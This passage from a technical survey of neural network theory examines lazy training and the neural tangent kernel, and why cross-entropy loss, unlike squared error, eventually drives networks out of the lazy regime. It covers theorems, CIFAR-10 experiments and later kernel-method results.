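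The *Deep learning theory lecture notes* give a shorter version of this proof for squared error, and add that staying near initialisation for ever "is not the general case". In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, Oberweis and Cayci (2025) added noise that imitates training on random batches of data. They also assumed a strongly convex loss, and proved that, for a large enough α, the parameters stay near w₀ indefinitely with high probability.

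Theorem 2.5 does not require over-parameterisation, so it applies when the model cannot fit every possible set of outputs, as when the loss is an average over an infinite population of inputs. The loss must still be strongly convex, the initial output must be zero, and the number of independent directions in which the parameters can move the outputs must stay constant near w₀. If α is large enough, gradient flow then converges exponentially fast to a local minimum close to w₀. A better solution may exist further away, but lazy training will not reach it. Chizat and colleagues saw this with a network of 50 neurons on 100-dimensional inputs, which ended at a higher population loss when its initial weights were large.

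If R is never negative and is strongly convex, with curvature of at least m, its minimiser lies within √(2R(0)/m) of a zero output. Dividing by α shrinks this radius, so a large enough α puts the solution inside the small region where the model is nearly linear. As m approaches zero, the radius grows without limit, and no finite α is large enough.

### Where cross-entropy fails the conditions

The curvature of the logistic loss is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct label, so it is never above ¼. Plenk and colleagues show in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that the curvature of softmax cross-entropy is never above ½ for any number of classes. Cross-entropy therefore satisfies the condition of Theorem 2.2, and a large α makes training lazy up to any fixed time.

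The condition of Theorem 2.4 fails because the curvature has no positive lower limit:

| Logit in favour of the correct label | Loss | Size of slope | Curvature p(1 − p) | Slope² / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

For squared error, the last two columns would be 1 and 2 in every row. With logistic loss, the values in these columns tend to zero, so m = 0 and the formula for C₀ gives zero. Logistic loss also has no finite minimiser y*, so the condition α > ‖y*‖/C₀ has no meaning.

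Restricting the logits to a moderate range still leaves a large factor in the required α. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), if all the logits for q classes lie between −B and B, the curvature is at least e^(−2B)/q in every direction that changes the probabilities. With ten classes and B = 5, this bound is about 0.0000045. The ratio M/m is then about 110,000, and the required α is multiplied by the 3/2 power of this ratio, about 37 million. The loss would still have no minimiser, because it keeps falling towards the edge of the allowed range and beyond it.

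The proof of exponential decay uses only the inequality between slope and height, known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Plenk and colleagues point out that strong convexity implies this condition but is not necessary for it. Softmax cross-entropy can never be strongly convex, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. But it satisfies the PL condition throughout training if the target gives every class some probability.

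The constant from the proof can be extremely small. For example, it is of order 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with ten classes, zero initial logits and a target that gives 0.01 to each wrong class. This is a worst-case figure, and the true decay near the minimum is far faster.

With ordinary labels, which give the correct class probability 1, the PL condition fails. The last column of the table shows why, and *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) gives the general argument. At a large margin z the loss is about e^(−z) and the squared slope is about e^(−2z), so the ratio of squared slope to loss goes to zero as z grows. This happens even if every example is on the correct side by a fixed margin, because the margins keep growing. The loss keeps falling, but the proof no longer establishes an exponential rate. The bound on the total distance then fails too, because it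 came from adding up an exponentially decaying speed.

### Finite-time laziness is not escape

Other early work also guaranteed results for cross-entropy only up to a finite point in training. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved that wide networks reach low training loss. For convex losses in general, they assumed a minimiser at a bounded distance. For cross-entropy, they proved only that training reaches perfect accuracy within a certain number of steps. They stop training when the gradient of the loss with respect to each example's logits has size below ¼. The correct class then has a probability above ¾, so the network classifies the example correctly. The loss is still positive at that point, and training could continue.

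Chizat and colleagues do not discuss cross-entropy in their theorems. They mention it only as the loss for one of their experiments with image classifiers. Their results prove that training with cross-entropy is lazy up to a fixed time, but do not settle whether it stays lazy after that. The failure of a theorem's condition does not imply that its conclusion is false, and two small models from the previous section show that laziness can either persist or fail.

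The model h = u − 100v², with u and v starting at zero, stays lazy for ever under logistic loss with label +1, even though u grows without bound, because only u moves.

The pair of neurons with four weights eventually leaves the lazy regime. As under squared error, pq stays at 1 and p² − q² equals the output divided by α. Under logistic loss the output grows without limit, so p does too, and the slopes move far from their initial values. This happens only once the output is comparable to α, which takes a time exponential in α, so whether the model counts as lazy depends on the order in which α and training time grow.

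The loss is the same in both cases and fails the same condition. The cases differ in whether the model's slopes change along the path the parameters follow under that loss. A proof that training escapes the lazy regime must therefore use properties of the model as well as the loss. For wide networks, Plenk and colleagues credit such a proof to Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), who showed that the tangent kernel itself can diverge during cross-entropy training.

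## What happened when Chizat, Oyallon and Bach made real networks lazy?

The theorems give conditions under which a model trains lazily, but they don't show whether a lazy network performs well. Chizat and colleagues tested this on a small synthetic task and on image classifiers, and in both cases the lazy networks did much worse on new data than ordinary ones. Their widest classifiers are the most relevant to the choice of loss, because they stayed close to their initialisation even though they were trained with cross-entropy.

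### Three neurons in 100 dimensions

The synthetic task is a larger version of the student-teacher problem from the first section. A student with 50 hidden neurons is trained with squared error to match a teacher with three, using 1,000 random inputs on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions. The initialisation is symmetrised, and the initial weights have standard deviation τ. Because the network is 2-homogeneous, τ² has the same role as α.

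The test loss, averaged over ten runs, rose with τ and then levelled off at exactly the loss of the linearised model. Chizat and colleagues also recorded the lowest test loss reached during training. They did this to rule out a lack of regularisation as the cause of the poor results, since early stopping regularises kernel methods.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, found the reason for such a gap in a similar problem that they could solve exactly. Their target is a quadratic function of d Gaussian inputs, the N neurons have quadratic activations, and data are unlimited. If the target depends equally on r of the d directions and N is smaller than d, the linearised model leaves unexplained a fraction

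(1 − ρ)² (1 − r/d) + (1 − ρ) r/d, with ρ = N/d,

of the target's variance. With 50 neurons, 100 dimensions and three relevant directions, that is about 26%. A fully trained network of the same size leaves nothing, because its neurons turn towards the directions that matter, while the linearised model can use only the random directions it started with. Once there are as many neurons as dimensions, both models fit a quadratic target perfectly. For harder targets, width helps the linearised model much less. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that, to learn a single neuron, it needs a number of neurons exponential in the dimension.

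### Scaling up VGG-11

For real data, Chizat and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters at every position in the image), with squared error divided by α², and subtracted the initial function from the output. They trained at every power of ten from α = 1 to α = 10⁷ for 70 epochs, or passes through the data, which was long enough for accuracy to level off at α = 1. An initial learning rate of 1 worked best at each of these values, but it made training diverge when α was below 1.

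To see whether a network had become linear, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach measured the stability of activations, which is the share of neurons that are on for the same inputs after training as before it, computed on the test images and averaged over the ReLU layers. A value near 100% is strong evidence of laziness, but not proof. In the one-neuron example from the first section, doubling both weights leaves the neuron on, but the linearised model then gives the wrong output.

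As α grew, test accuracy fell sharply and then levelled off, which suggests that the network had reached its lazy limit. Training accuracy was also low at large α, and the training loss was far from zero for every α of 10 or more. This surprised the researchers, because the linearised VGG-11 has far more parameters than it needs to fit the data.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach traced the problem to the tangent kernel. On 500 images with ten outputs each, the kernel has 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest were about ten times the size of the others, and the rest fell roughly as 1/i, where i is an eigenvalue's rank. On that pattern the smallest eigenvalue is about 5,000 times smaller than the largest, so the corresponding part of the error shrinks about 5,000 times more slowly. The kernel for the full training set has a hundred times as many eigenvalues. Images made of random pixels gave a similar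 pattern, so the slow directions seem to come from the linearised network rather than the photographs.

### Wide networks trained with cross-entropy

A reviewer asked whether the experiments could compare over-parameterised networks with smaller ones. Chizat and colleagues' *Response to reviewers for the paper* reports a new run with a VGG network eight times as wide, which has about 64 times as many parameters. The published version adds a ResNet-18, a network with shortcut connections between layers, at seven times its usual width.

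Unlike the sweep, these runs use cross-entropy loss divided by α², a batch size of 8, and initial weights that are 1.3 times as large for VGG-11 and 1.2 times as large for ResNet-18. The linearised versions use α = 10⁷. For comparison, Chizat and colleagues list the published scores of two methods that also learn no representation. One applies a linear classifier to the output of the scattering transform, a fixed set of image filters, and the other uses random features.

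| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, wide, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, wide, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, wide, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, wide, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Scattering transform | not given | 82.3% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |

The stability of activations was 100% in the linearised runs. At α = 10⁷, a logit of 10 requires the unscaled output to change by only 10⁻⁶, so the weights barely had to move. Cross-entropy alone therefore does not push a network out of the lazy regime within an ordinary training run.

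### Why the logits did not run away

The theory predicts this result. Under cross-entropy, the logits can grow without limit once the model classifies every training example correctly. Until then, the misclassified examples limit this growth, because enlarging their logits eventually raises their loss. When training stopped, the linearised VGG-11 still misclassified 39% of its training images and the linearised ResNet-18 misclassified 45%, so neither was near the stage at which logits grow without limit.

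At this scale, the network would have stayed lazy even if it had fitted the data perfectly. In the one-weight logistic model of the previous section, the output would take about e^(10⁷) units of time to become comparable to α = 10⁷. The linearised runs show that a large enough α keeps cross-entropy training lazy in practice, consistent with the finite-time theorem. They don't show what happens to networks with an ordinary output scale that keep training after they fit their data. According to a theorem in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, wide networks trained with a convex loss can stay lazy for all time if training includes a penalty that pulls the parameters towards w₀. The 2019 runs instead stayed lazy because α was huge and training stopped.

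### What the scores do and do not support

Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult, high-dimensional tasks. They accepted that networks with standard initialisation become lazy as all their layers grow without limit, but argued that networks that perform well are far from that limit.

The drop of about 30 points could have come from the lazy networks learning no features or from their failure to fit the training data, and the experiments do not separate these two causes. The two fixed-feature methods learned no representation either, yet scored more than 20 points higher than the linearised VGG-11. So the absence of feature learning cannot explain the whole drop, and a better-conditioned linear problem might have recovered some of it. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach knew of one such case, a linearised convolutional network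 with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%, but left open whether variations on standard networks could compete.

They also left out batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals during training and was standard in the best image networks of the time. This kept the VGG-11 sweep simple but made it less like common practice. The NeurIPS area chair who accepted their paper likewise remarked that the models it assumed were far from those in real use.

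### Linearised networks after 2019

Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, trained the linearised model directly, without a large α. They chose squared error for their classification tasks, reasoning that a network trained with cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero loss and so must eventually leave the region where the linear approximation holds. The 2019 runs do not contradict this, since they stopped long before that point.

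Chizat, Oyallon and Bach found that on CIFAR-10, the small convolutional network LeNet reached 62.5% test accuracy and its linearised version 42.3%. The linearised version also fitted only 42.9% of its training images. When they made the layers 60 times as wide, the linearised model's training accuracy rose to 94.1%, but its test accuracy was still 13 points below the full network's, at 65.6% against 78.8%. Poor fitting therefore explains only part of the gap. The gap also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it shrank from 6 points to half a point over the same range of widths.

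A network's tangent kernel also improves quickly once ordinary training begins. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) trained networks normally for a while, then linearised them and trained only the linearised model. Linearising after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of what linearising at initialisation gave, and linearising after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs matched full training. The advantage of non-linear training in the first few epochs persisted at very low learning rates and in networks without batch normalisation. So the early movement away from w₀ accounts for much of the accuracy that a lazy network lacks, and the lack of batch normalisation is unlikely to have caused the 2019 result.

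More recent experiments find smaller gaps when the change of scale is milder. In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 reached 53% accuracy with the usual softmax and 44% with α = 15. Lazy training can do better when data are scarce. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) compares frozen kernels with kernels that adapt during training, in a regression task on two CIFAR-10 classes. The adaptive kernels did better except in a narrow range of small training sets, where feature learning could overfit.

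### How far fixed kernels have come

A kernel method can avoid the slow directions of gradient descent by solving the linear problem directly. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, computed the exact tangent kernel of infinitely wide convolutional networks and came within about 6 points of the matching finite network without batch normalisation and similar additions. In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020), a fixed kernel built up layer by layer to mirror a simple convolutional network came within 3 points of that network. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, expanded the CIFAR-10 training set 20-fold with altered copies of the images and set what was then the record for a pure kernel method.

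| Fixed features on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Comparable network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet at 60 times its width, linearised (Samarin and colleagues) | 65.6% | 78.8% |
| Infinitely wide 21-layer network (Arora and colleagues) | 77.1% | 83.3% |
| Layer-by-layer kernel (*Neural Kernels Without Tangents*) | 90% | 93% |
| Tuned kernel, 20-fold data (Adlam and colleagues) | 91.2% | 96.0% |

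The 2019 scores of 56.7% and 61.7% are therefore far below what a classifier can achieve without learning features inside a network. But the later kernels took a great deal of design and computing. One such kernel for CIFAR-10 takes around 300 hours to compute on a graphics processor, against less than a minute for a standard kernel. As in the VGG-11 sweep, the eigenvalues of Adlam and colleagues' kernels spanned several orders of magnitude, so they needed high numerical precision and a specialised solver.

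Some of the best kernels are also less fixed than they look. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021), Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues, including Oyallon, showed that the methods scoring 87–90% depend on a preliminary step that adapts to the data, usually a dictionary of small image patches. With such a dictionary, a single layer of patches and a linear classifier were enough to score in the same range. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10 in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) with a kernel that learns its representation, but their model is no longer lazy.

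In 2026, Simon and colleagues still listed the lack of feature learning as the most notable way linearised networks are unrealistic. They also noted that theories based on these networks often overestimate how much data a network needs.

The α sweep has become a standard test. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, reused VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 to check a measure of how well a network's last layer separates the classes, and found that the measure rose more when training was richer. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, repeated the sweep over ten orders of magnitude, with both squared error and cross-entropy, on networks that included vision transformers. Their networks reached the lazy limit at large output scales, and accuracy improved as the scale fell, until it levelled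 off. They drew fresh images at every step, so their networks never reached the stage where a fixed training set has been memorised and cross-entropy can fall only through larger logits.

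## Why do weights trained with cross-entropy keep moving?

Cross-entropy has no finite minimum when a model can classify all its training examples correctly, so the weights keep moving, though more and more slowly. In a standard network, this movement eventually changes the tangent kernel, no matter how wide the network is.

### One training example

Suppose a model is linear in its parameters, initially outputs zero, and is trained on one example. The gradient of its output with respect to the parameters never changes, so the parameters move along a straight line. Their distance from their initial value w₀ is |u|/√K, where u is the output and K, the tangent kernel's value at the example, is the squared length of that gradient.

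Under squared error with target y, gradient flow gives

u(t) = y (1 − exp(−Kt)),

so the parameters come to rest at a distance |y|/√K. Under logistic loss with label +1, the equation for the one-weight model in the third section becomes

u + e^u = 1 + Kt.

After a short time e^u is much larger than u, so the output is about ln(Kt) and the distance about ln(Kt)/√K. With K = 1, the output and the distance are equal:

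| Time | Output, squared error with target 1 | Output, logistic loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| 10³ | 1.0 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 10⁶ | 1.0 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 10⁹ | 1.0 | 20.7 | 0.000000001 |

Under squared error, the parameters' speed decays exponentially, so they travel a finite distance. Under logistic loss, their speed is √K times the probability the network gives the wrong label, and late in training that probability is about 1/(Kt). The speed is then proportional to 1/t, so the distance grows with the logarithm of t, without limit. Every tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the output.

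A larger K makes the weights move less, but with logistic loss they never stop moving. With K = 100, weights trained with squared error stop at a distance of 0.1 from their initialisation. Weights trained with logistic loss pass a distance of 1 at about t = 220 and a distance of 2 at about t = 4.9 million.

This affects how wide a network must be to stay lazy. According to *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, for any radius there is a width beyond which the network's curvature is small everywhere within that radius of w₀. Under squared error, the weights stay within one radius for all of training, so a single width is enough to keep the network lazy. Under logistic loss, they eventually move beyond any radius, so no finite width keeps the network lazy if training continues indefinitely.

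### Separable data

Logits grow without limit only if the model can get every training example right. If the same input appears four times, three times with label +1 and once with label −1, the logistic loss is lowest when the model gives label +1 a probability of ¾, which means an output of ln 3, or about 1.1. Gradient flow therefore stops at a finite output, as it would under squared error.

A dataset is linearly separable if some weight vector w* puts every example on the correct side, so that yₙ w*·xₙ > 0 for all n. Multiplying w* by larger and larger constants then pushes every margin towards infinity and the cross-entropy loss towards zero, so no finite weight vector minimises the loss.

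*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses gradient descent in this case and first shows that the weights must diverge. Moving the weights in the direction w* increases every margin and lowers every example's loss, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite point. But gradient descent with a small enough step size does drive the gradient to zero, which is possible only if the weights go to infinity.

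Their main theorem gives the path:

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector with yₙ ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. The norm of w therefore diverges, while its direction converges to that of ŵ, the separator with the largest margin. (The next section considers how late in training this direction emerges.)

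The logarithm comes from the exponential tail of the loss. Suppose the weights are already g(t) ŵ, with g large. The examples nearest the boundary then have margin g, and the slope of their loss is about e^(−g). Examples further away have exponentially smaller slopes and soon contribute almost nothing. So g grows at a rate of about e^(−g), which gives g ≈ log t.

With a single example, ŵ has length 1/√K, which agrees with the formula above. In an illustration by Soudry and colleagues, the nearest examples are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) with label +1, and their mirror images through the origin with label −1. Here ŵ is (0.5, 0.5), so the norm of the weights eventually grows by about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in training time. The illustration's twelve other points are further from the boundary and don't affect this rate.

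With separable data and logistic loss, the initial weights become negligible beside the growing term ŵ log t, so the limiting direction does not depend on the starting point, unlike the solution reached under squared error. The theorem also holds for softmax cross-entropy with any number of classes, if some choice of weights gives each example's correct class the highest score.

A linearised network can easily separate its training data. If its kernel matrix on the training inputs is invertible, the network can produce any outputs on those inputs, so it can fit any labels, including random ones. Training with cross-entropy then makes its logits diverge, even if the inputs themselves are not linearly separable.

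Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, momentum and a constant learning rate:

| Epoch | Norm of the last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

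The norm rose by 6.7 while the number of epochs grew eightfold, and by 7.2 during the next tenfold increase, which is close to logarithmic growth. The validation loss more than doubled even though the error fell, because the loss on misclassified images rises as the logits grow. The theorem covers the last layer only if its input features stop changing. The experiment illustrates the growth but does not compare the two losses, because it included no squared-error run.

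### Why the tangent kernel cannot stay fixed

Lazy training can continue even when the weights move without limit, as in the earlier model h = u − 100v². But Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved in *Divergence of Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that standard networks cannot stay lazy while their weights move without limit.

They study ReLU networks with several hidden layers of width m, both fully connected and with residual connections, trained by gradient flow on n examples with two classes. They first prove that the infinite-width kernel K∞ is strictly positive definite, which means that its matrix on any set of distinct inputs has a smallest eigenvalue λ₀ above zero. The labels can therefore be arbitrary. Three results follow:

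- Theorem 1: if the smallest eigenvalue of the network's own kernel matrix stays above some positive constant throughout training, the output on every training example goes to infinity.
- Corollary 1: under the same condition, the largest change in any single parameter has no upper limit.
- Theorem 2: for any initial weights and any finite width, there are two inputs x and x′ for which |K_t(x, x′) − K∞(x, x′)| reaches at least λ₀/(2n²) at some time t, where K_t is the network's kernel at that time.

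Only Theorem 2 is unconditional. Theorem 1 and its corollary assume that the kernel matrix never comes close to being singular, and Yu and colleagues use them as steps in the proof of Theorem 2.

Earlier work showed that, for squared error, the largest gap between K_t and K∞ over all inputs and times shrinks to zero as the width grows. Theorem 2 rules this out for cross-entropy, because λ₀/(2n²) does not depend on the width.

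### The proof by contradiction

Suppose the theorem is false, so the kernel always stays within λ₀/(2n²) of K∞ on every pair of training inputs. Together, these differences across the n² entries of the kernel matrix can shift its smallest eigenvalue by at most λ₀/2, so this eigenvalue is always at least λ₀/2.

Now let uᵢ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label for example i. The proof follows the quantity

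V = −Σᵢ ln(1 − uᵢ).

Since 1 − uᵢ is the probability of the correct label, V is the training loss. It serves as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall under gradient flow, and it falls at a rate of at least (λ₀/2) Σᵢ uᵢ². (The paper's proof sketch omits the minus sign, which would make V negative and rising, but the full proof in the appendix includes it.)

V cannot fall below zero, so it must approach some limit V*. If V* were positive, at least one example would always have a loss of V*/n or more, and its uᵢ would be at least 1 − exp(−V*/n). V would then always fall at a rate of at least some fixed positive number and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So V tends to zero, every uᵢ tends to zero, and every output goes to infinity with the correct sign.

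The output is a sum over the m neurons of the last hidden layer, each contributing its activation times its output weight. Because this finite sum grows without limit, at least one neuron has an unbounded activation or output weight. The kernel's value K_t(x, x) is the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to each parameter. The slope with respect to an output weight is the neuron's activation, and the slope with respect to a neuron's bias is √(2/m) times its output weight while the neuron is on. In either case K_t(x, x) is unbounded, which contradicts the assumption that the kernel stays close to K∞.

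For a fully connected network, these two kinds of slope also give a simple inequality. The sum of their squares is at least twice their product, so

K_t(x, x) ≥ 2 √(2/m) · |f(x)|.

The kernel must therefore grow once the logit is large compared with √m. At a width of 2,000, a logit of 10 guarantees only that the kernel is at least about 0.6. The logit grows only logarithmically with time, so this limit on laziness takes effect very late in a wide network.

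The theorem's bound, λ₀/(2n²), is also small. With six examples it is λ₀/72, and with a thousand it is λ₀ divided by two million. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it shrinks as n grows, but argue that even a small gap makes the network hard to approximate by kernel regression. The proof allows a larger bound of λ₀/(2n), because changing every entry of an n × n matrix by at most δ moves its eigenvalues by at most nδ. But a gap of this size would not by itself make the network's predictions differ much from those of the linearised model.

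The theorem also gives no time by which the gap must appear. Yu and colleagues' conclusion that tangent kernel theory does not apply to classification is too strong, because they cite work showing that the theory holds for cross-entropy if the training time is fixed and the width grows. Their result instead fixes the width and lets the training time grow. A practitioner trains a network of fixed width for a limited time, and neither limit alone settles whether that network is lazy.

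According to a remark in the paper, Theorem 1 holds for any convex loss whose slope is always negative, so the divergence occurs because the loss has no minimum. The exponential tail of cross-entropy slows the movement. In the one-example model with K = 1, a loss that fell off like 1/u would give an output of about 144 at t = 10⁶, compared with 13.8 for logistic loss.

### What the experiments measured

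Yu and colleagues first trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 on six points evenly spaced around a circle. The labels alternated between 0 and 1, so no straight line could separate the classes. After 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, the outputs at all six points were still growing in size.

They then tracked the kernel between the fixed point (1, 0) and every other point on the circle. At initialisation, the curves became more stable as the width increased from 200 to 1,000 to 2,000, as the theory predicts. During training at width 2,000, the curve kept moving away from its initial shape. Training lasted about 1,000 units of gradient-flow time, so the logits were probably around 10 or less. For logits of that size, the inequality above gives a lower bound on the kernel of at most about 0.6, while the output weights alone contribute about 4 at initialisation. The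 kernel therefore moved well before the proof requires it to.

In their second experiment, they trained a four-layer network of width 500 to classify MNIST digits as odd or even. They trained it for 100,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.5, and the kernel values at three selected points kept changing. Plenk and colleagues repeated this test in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* and also saw the kernel diverge with ordinary labels. It did not diverge when they softened the labels or penalised the distance from w₀.

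Neither experiment by Yu and colleagues included a squared-error run with the same network and learning rate. The experiments show that the kernel moves under cross-entropy, but the comparison with squared error relies on earlier theory.

A fuller version of the paper, *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025), describes its result as qualitative and preliminary. The kernel seems to go to infinity in the experiments, but the paper neither proves nor disproves this and gives no rate.

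The proof has a gap. The kernel must be unbounded if its smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero, but that eigenvalue might instead come arbitrarily close to zero during training. The kernel would then differ from K∞, as Theorem 2 requires, without going to infinity.

### How fast the kernel grows in homogeneous networks

For many networks, other results on the growth of the weights fill this gap. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the work of Soudry and colleagues from linear models to D-homogeneous ones, such as ReLU networks with D layers and no biases. Once the training loss, summed over the examples, is below ln 2, every example is on the correct side. From then on,

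- the norm of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/D), and
- the loss falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/D)).

The output of a D-homogeneous network scales with the D-th power of the weight norm, so the logits can grow like log t while the norm grows only like the D-th root of log t. With three layers, the cube root of log t is only 1.9 at t = 10³ and 2.4 at t = 10⁶.

Although the weights grow more slowly in deeper networks, the kernel grows faster. In a D-homogeneous model, the inner product of the gradient and the weights equals D times the output. The gradient's length is therefore at least D|f|/‖w‖, and

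K(x, x) ≥ D² f(x)² / ‖w‖².

Inserting the growth rates for f and ‖w‖ shows that the kernel on the training examples grows at least as fast as (log t)^(2−2/D). With D = 1 the model is linear and the kernel stays constant. With D = 2 it grows like log t, and with D = 4 like (log t)^1.5, so the four-layer kernel would grow by a factor of about 2.8 between t = 10³ and t = 10⁶. The loss falls faster than 1/t because the growing kernel speeds up training, and its rate contains the same power of log t.

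Gradient descent on random batches behaves similarly. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) proves that after k steps the D-th power of the weight norm lies between two fixed multiples of log k, if k is large and the network separates the data with a large enough margin.

The networks in Yu and colleagues' theorem have residual connections or biases in several layers, so they are not exactly homogeneous. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, proved the same rates for nearly homogeneous networks, including ones with residual connections. Nearly homogeneous means that the departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than the output. The calculation above carries over because this departure becomes negligible relative to the output as the weights grow. Their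 proof uses the exponential loss e^(−yf), which logistic loss closely matches at large margins.

In these networks the kernel therefore goes to infinity, but only if training first brings the loss below a threshold. For nearly homogeneous networks, the threshold depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity. A homogeneous network must at least classify every training example correctly.

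## How small must the cross-entropy loss become before a network leaves the lazy regime?

The tangent kernel of a standard network trained with cross-entropy must eventually change, but if the initial weights are large, this may happen only at a training loss smaller than any ordinary run reaches. To reconcile two groups of theorems that seem to contradict each other, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, found where the lazy regime ends for a simple family of networks. A model with D layers and initial weights of size a leaves the lazy regime when log(1/ε) becomes comparable to a^D, where ε is the training loss.

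### Two limits and two classifiers

A two-class classifier uses only the sign of its output, so multiplying the output by a positive constant changes none of its predictions. When the logits diverge, the decision boundary that the network approaches determines its eventual predictions.

Theorems about large initial weights give one boundary for the lazy regime. By Theorem 2.2 of Chizat and colleagues, a homogeneous network with large enough initial weights follows its linearised model up to any fixed time. The linearised model is a linear classifier whose features are the network's initial gradients, so by the result of Soudry and colleagues it approaches the kernel max-margin classifier. This is the function of smallest norm, as measured by the initial tangent kernel, that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

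Theorems about unlimited training lead to another. Lyu and Li start a D-homogeneous network from any finite weights and assume that the loss at some point falls below a threshold. They follow the normalised margin, which is the margin divided by ‖w‖^D and doesn't change when all the weights grow in proportion. A smoothed version of it never decreases after that point. They also prove that the direction of the weights can settle only at a KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) point of the problem

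minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yₙ f(w, xₙ) ≥ 1 for every example n.

At a KKT point, no small change in the weights reduces their norm, to first order, without violating a constraint. A KKT point need not be the best solution overall. The optimisation problem does not include the size of the initial weights.

Lyu and Li show that the late-time classifier, like the lazy one, is a max-margin classifier for a tangent kernel, but its kernel is taken at the limiting direction of the weights instead of at initialisation.

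For networks with one hidden layer, Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, identify the late-time classifier more exactly. They use the prefactor 1/m and let the width m go to infinity. They assume that the initial neurons point in every direction and that training converges in direction, though this convergence remains unproved. The limit is then a global optimum of a max-margin problem, not merely a KKT point. The norm in that problem sums the sizes of the neurons' contributions, so it favours functions built from few neurons. The proof covers squared ReLU activations, while plain ReLU needs further assumptions.

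Moroshko and colleagues resolve the conflict through the order of the limits. For any fixed training time, a large enough a keeps the network close to its linearised model, but for any fixed a, long enough training takes it to the late-time classifier. The result is therefore the kernel max-margin classifier if a goes to infinity before the training time does, and the late-time classifier if the training time goes first. Squared error causes no such conflict, because a large enough a keeps the network close to its linearised model for all time.

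In Chizat and Bach's result, the classifier is the same whether width or training time goes to infinity first, because with the prefactor 1/m a wider network does not become lazier. But a larger initialisation makes their network lazy at first. They trained a network of 1,000 ReLU neurons on two-dimensional inputs, with initial weights of standard deviation 40. The decision boundary first approached that of the kernel max-margin classifier, then moved to that of the late-time classifier. Their theorem gives no rate, so it does not predict when this move happens.

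### One training example

The smallest model in the family that Moroshko and colleagues study can be solved by hand. Its output is

f = u₊² − u₋²,

with both weights starting at a, and it has one training example with input 1 and label +1. The formula for the kernel follows from an equation in their appendix. The numbers in this subsection are an original calculation from that formula, not published results.

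Under gradient flow with loss ℓ,

du₊/dt = −2u₊ ℓ′(f) and du₋/dt = 2u₋ ℓ′(f).

One weight grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks, so their product stays at a². The tangent kernel is the sum of the squared slopes, 4u₊² + 4u₋². Since (u₊² + u₋²)² = (u₊² − u₋²)² + 4(u₊u₋)², this gives

K = 4√(f² + 4a⁴).

The kernel starts at 8a², and by the time the output reaches f it has grown by a factor of

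√(1 + f²/(4a⁴)).

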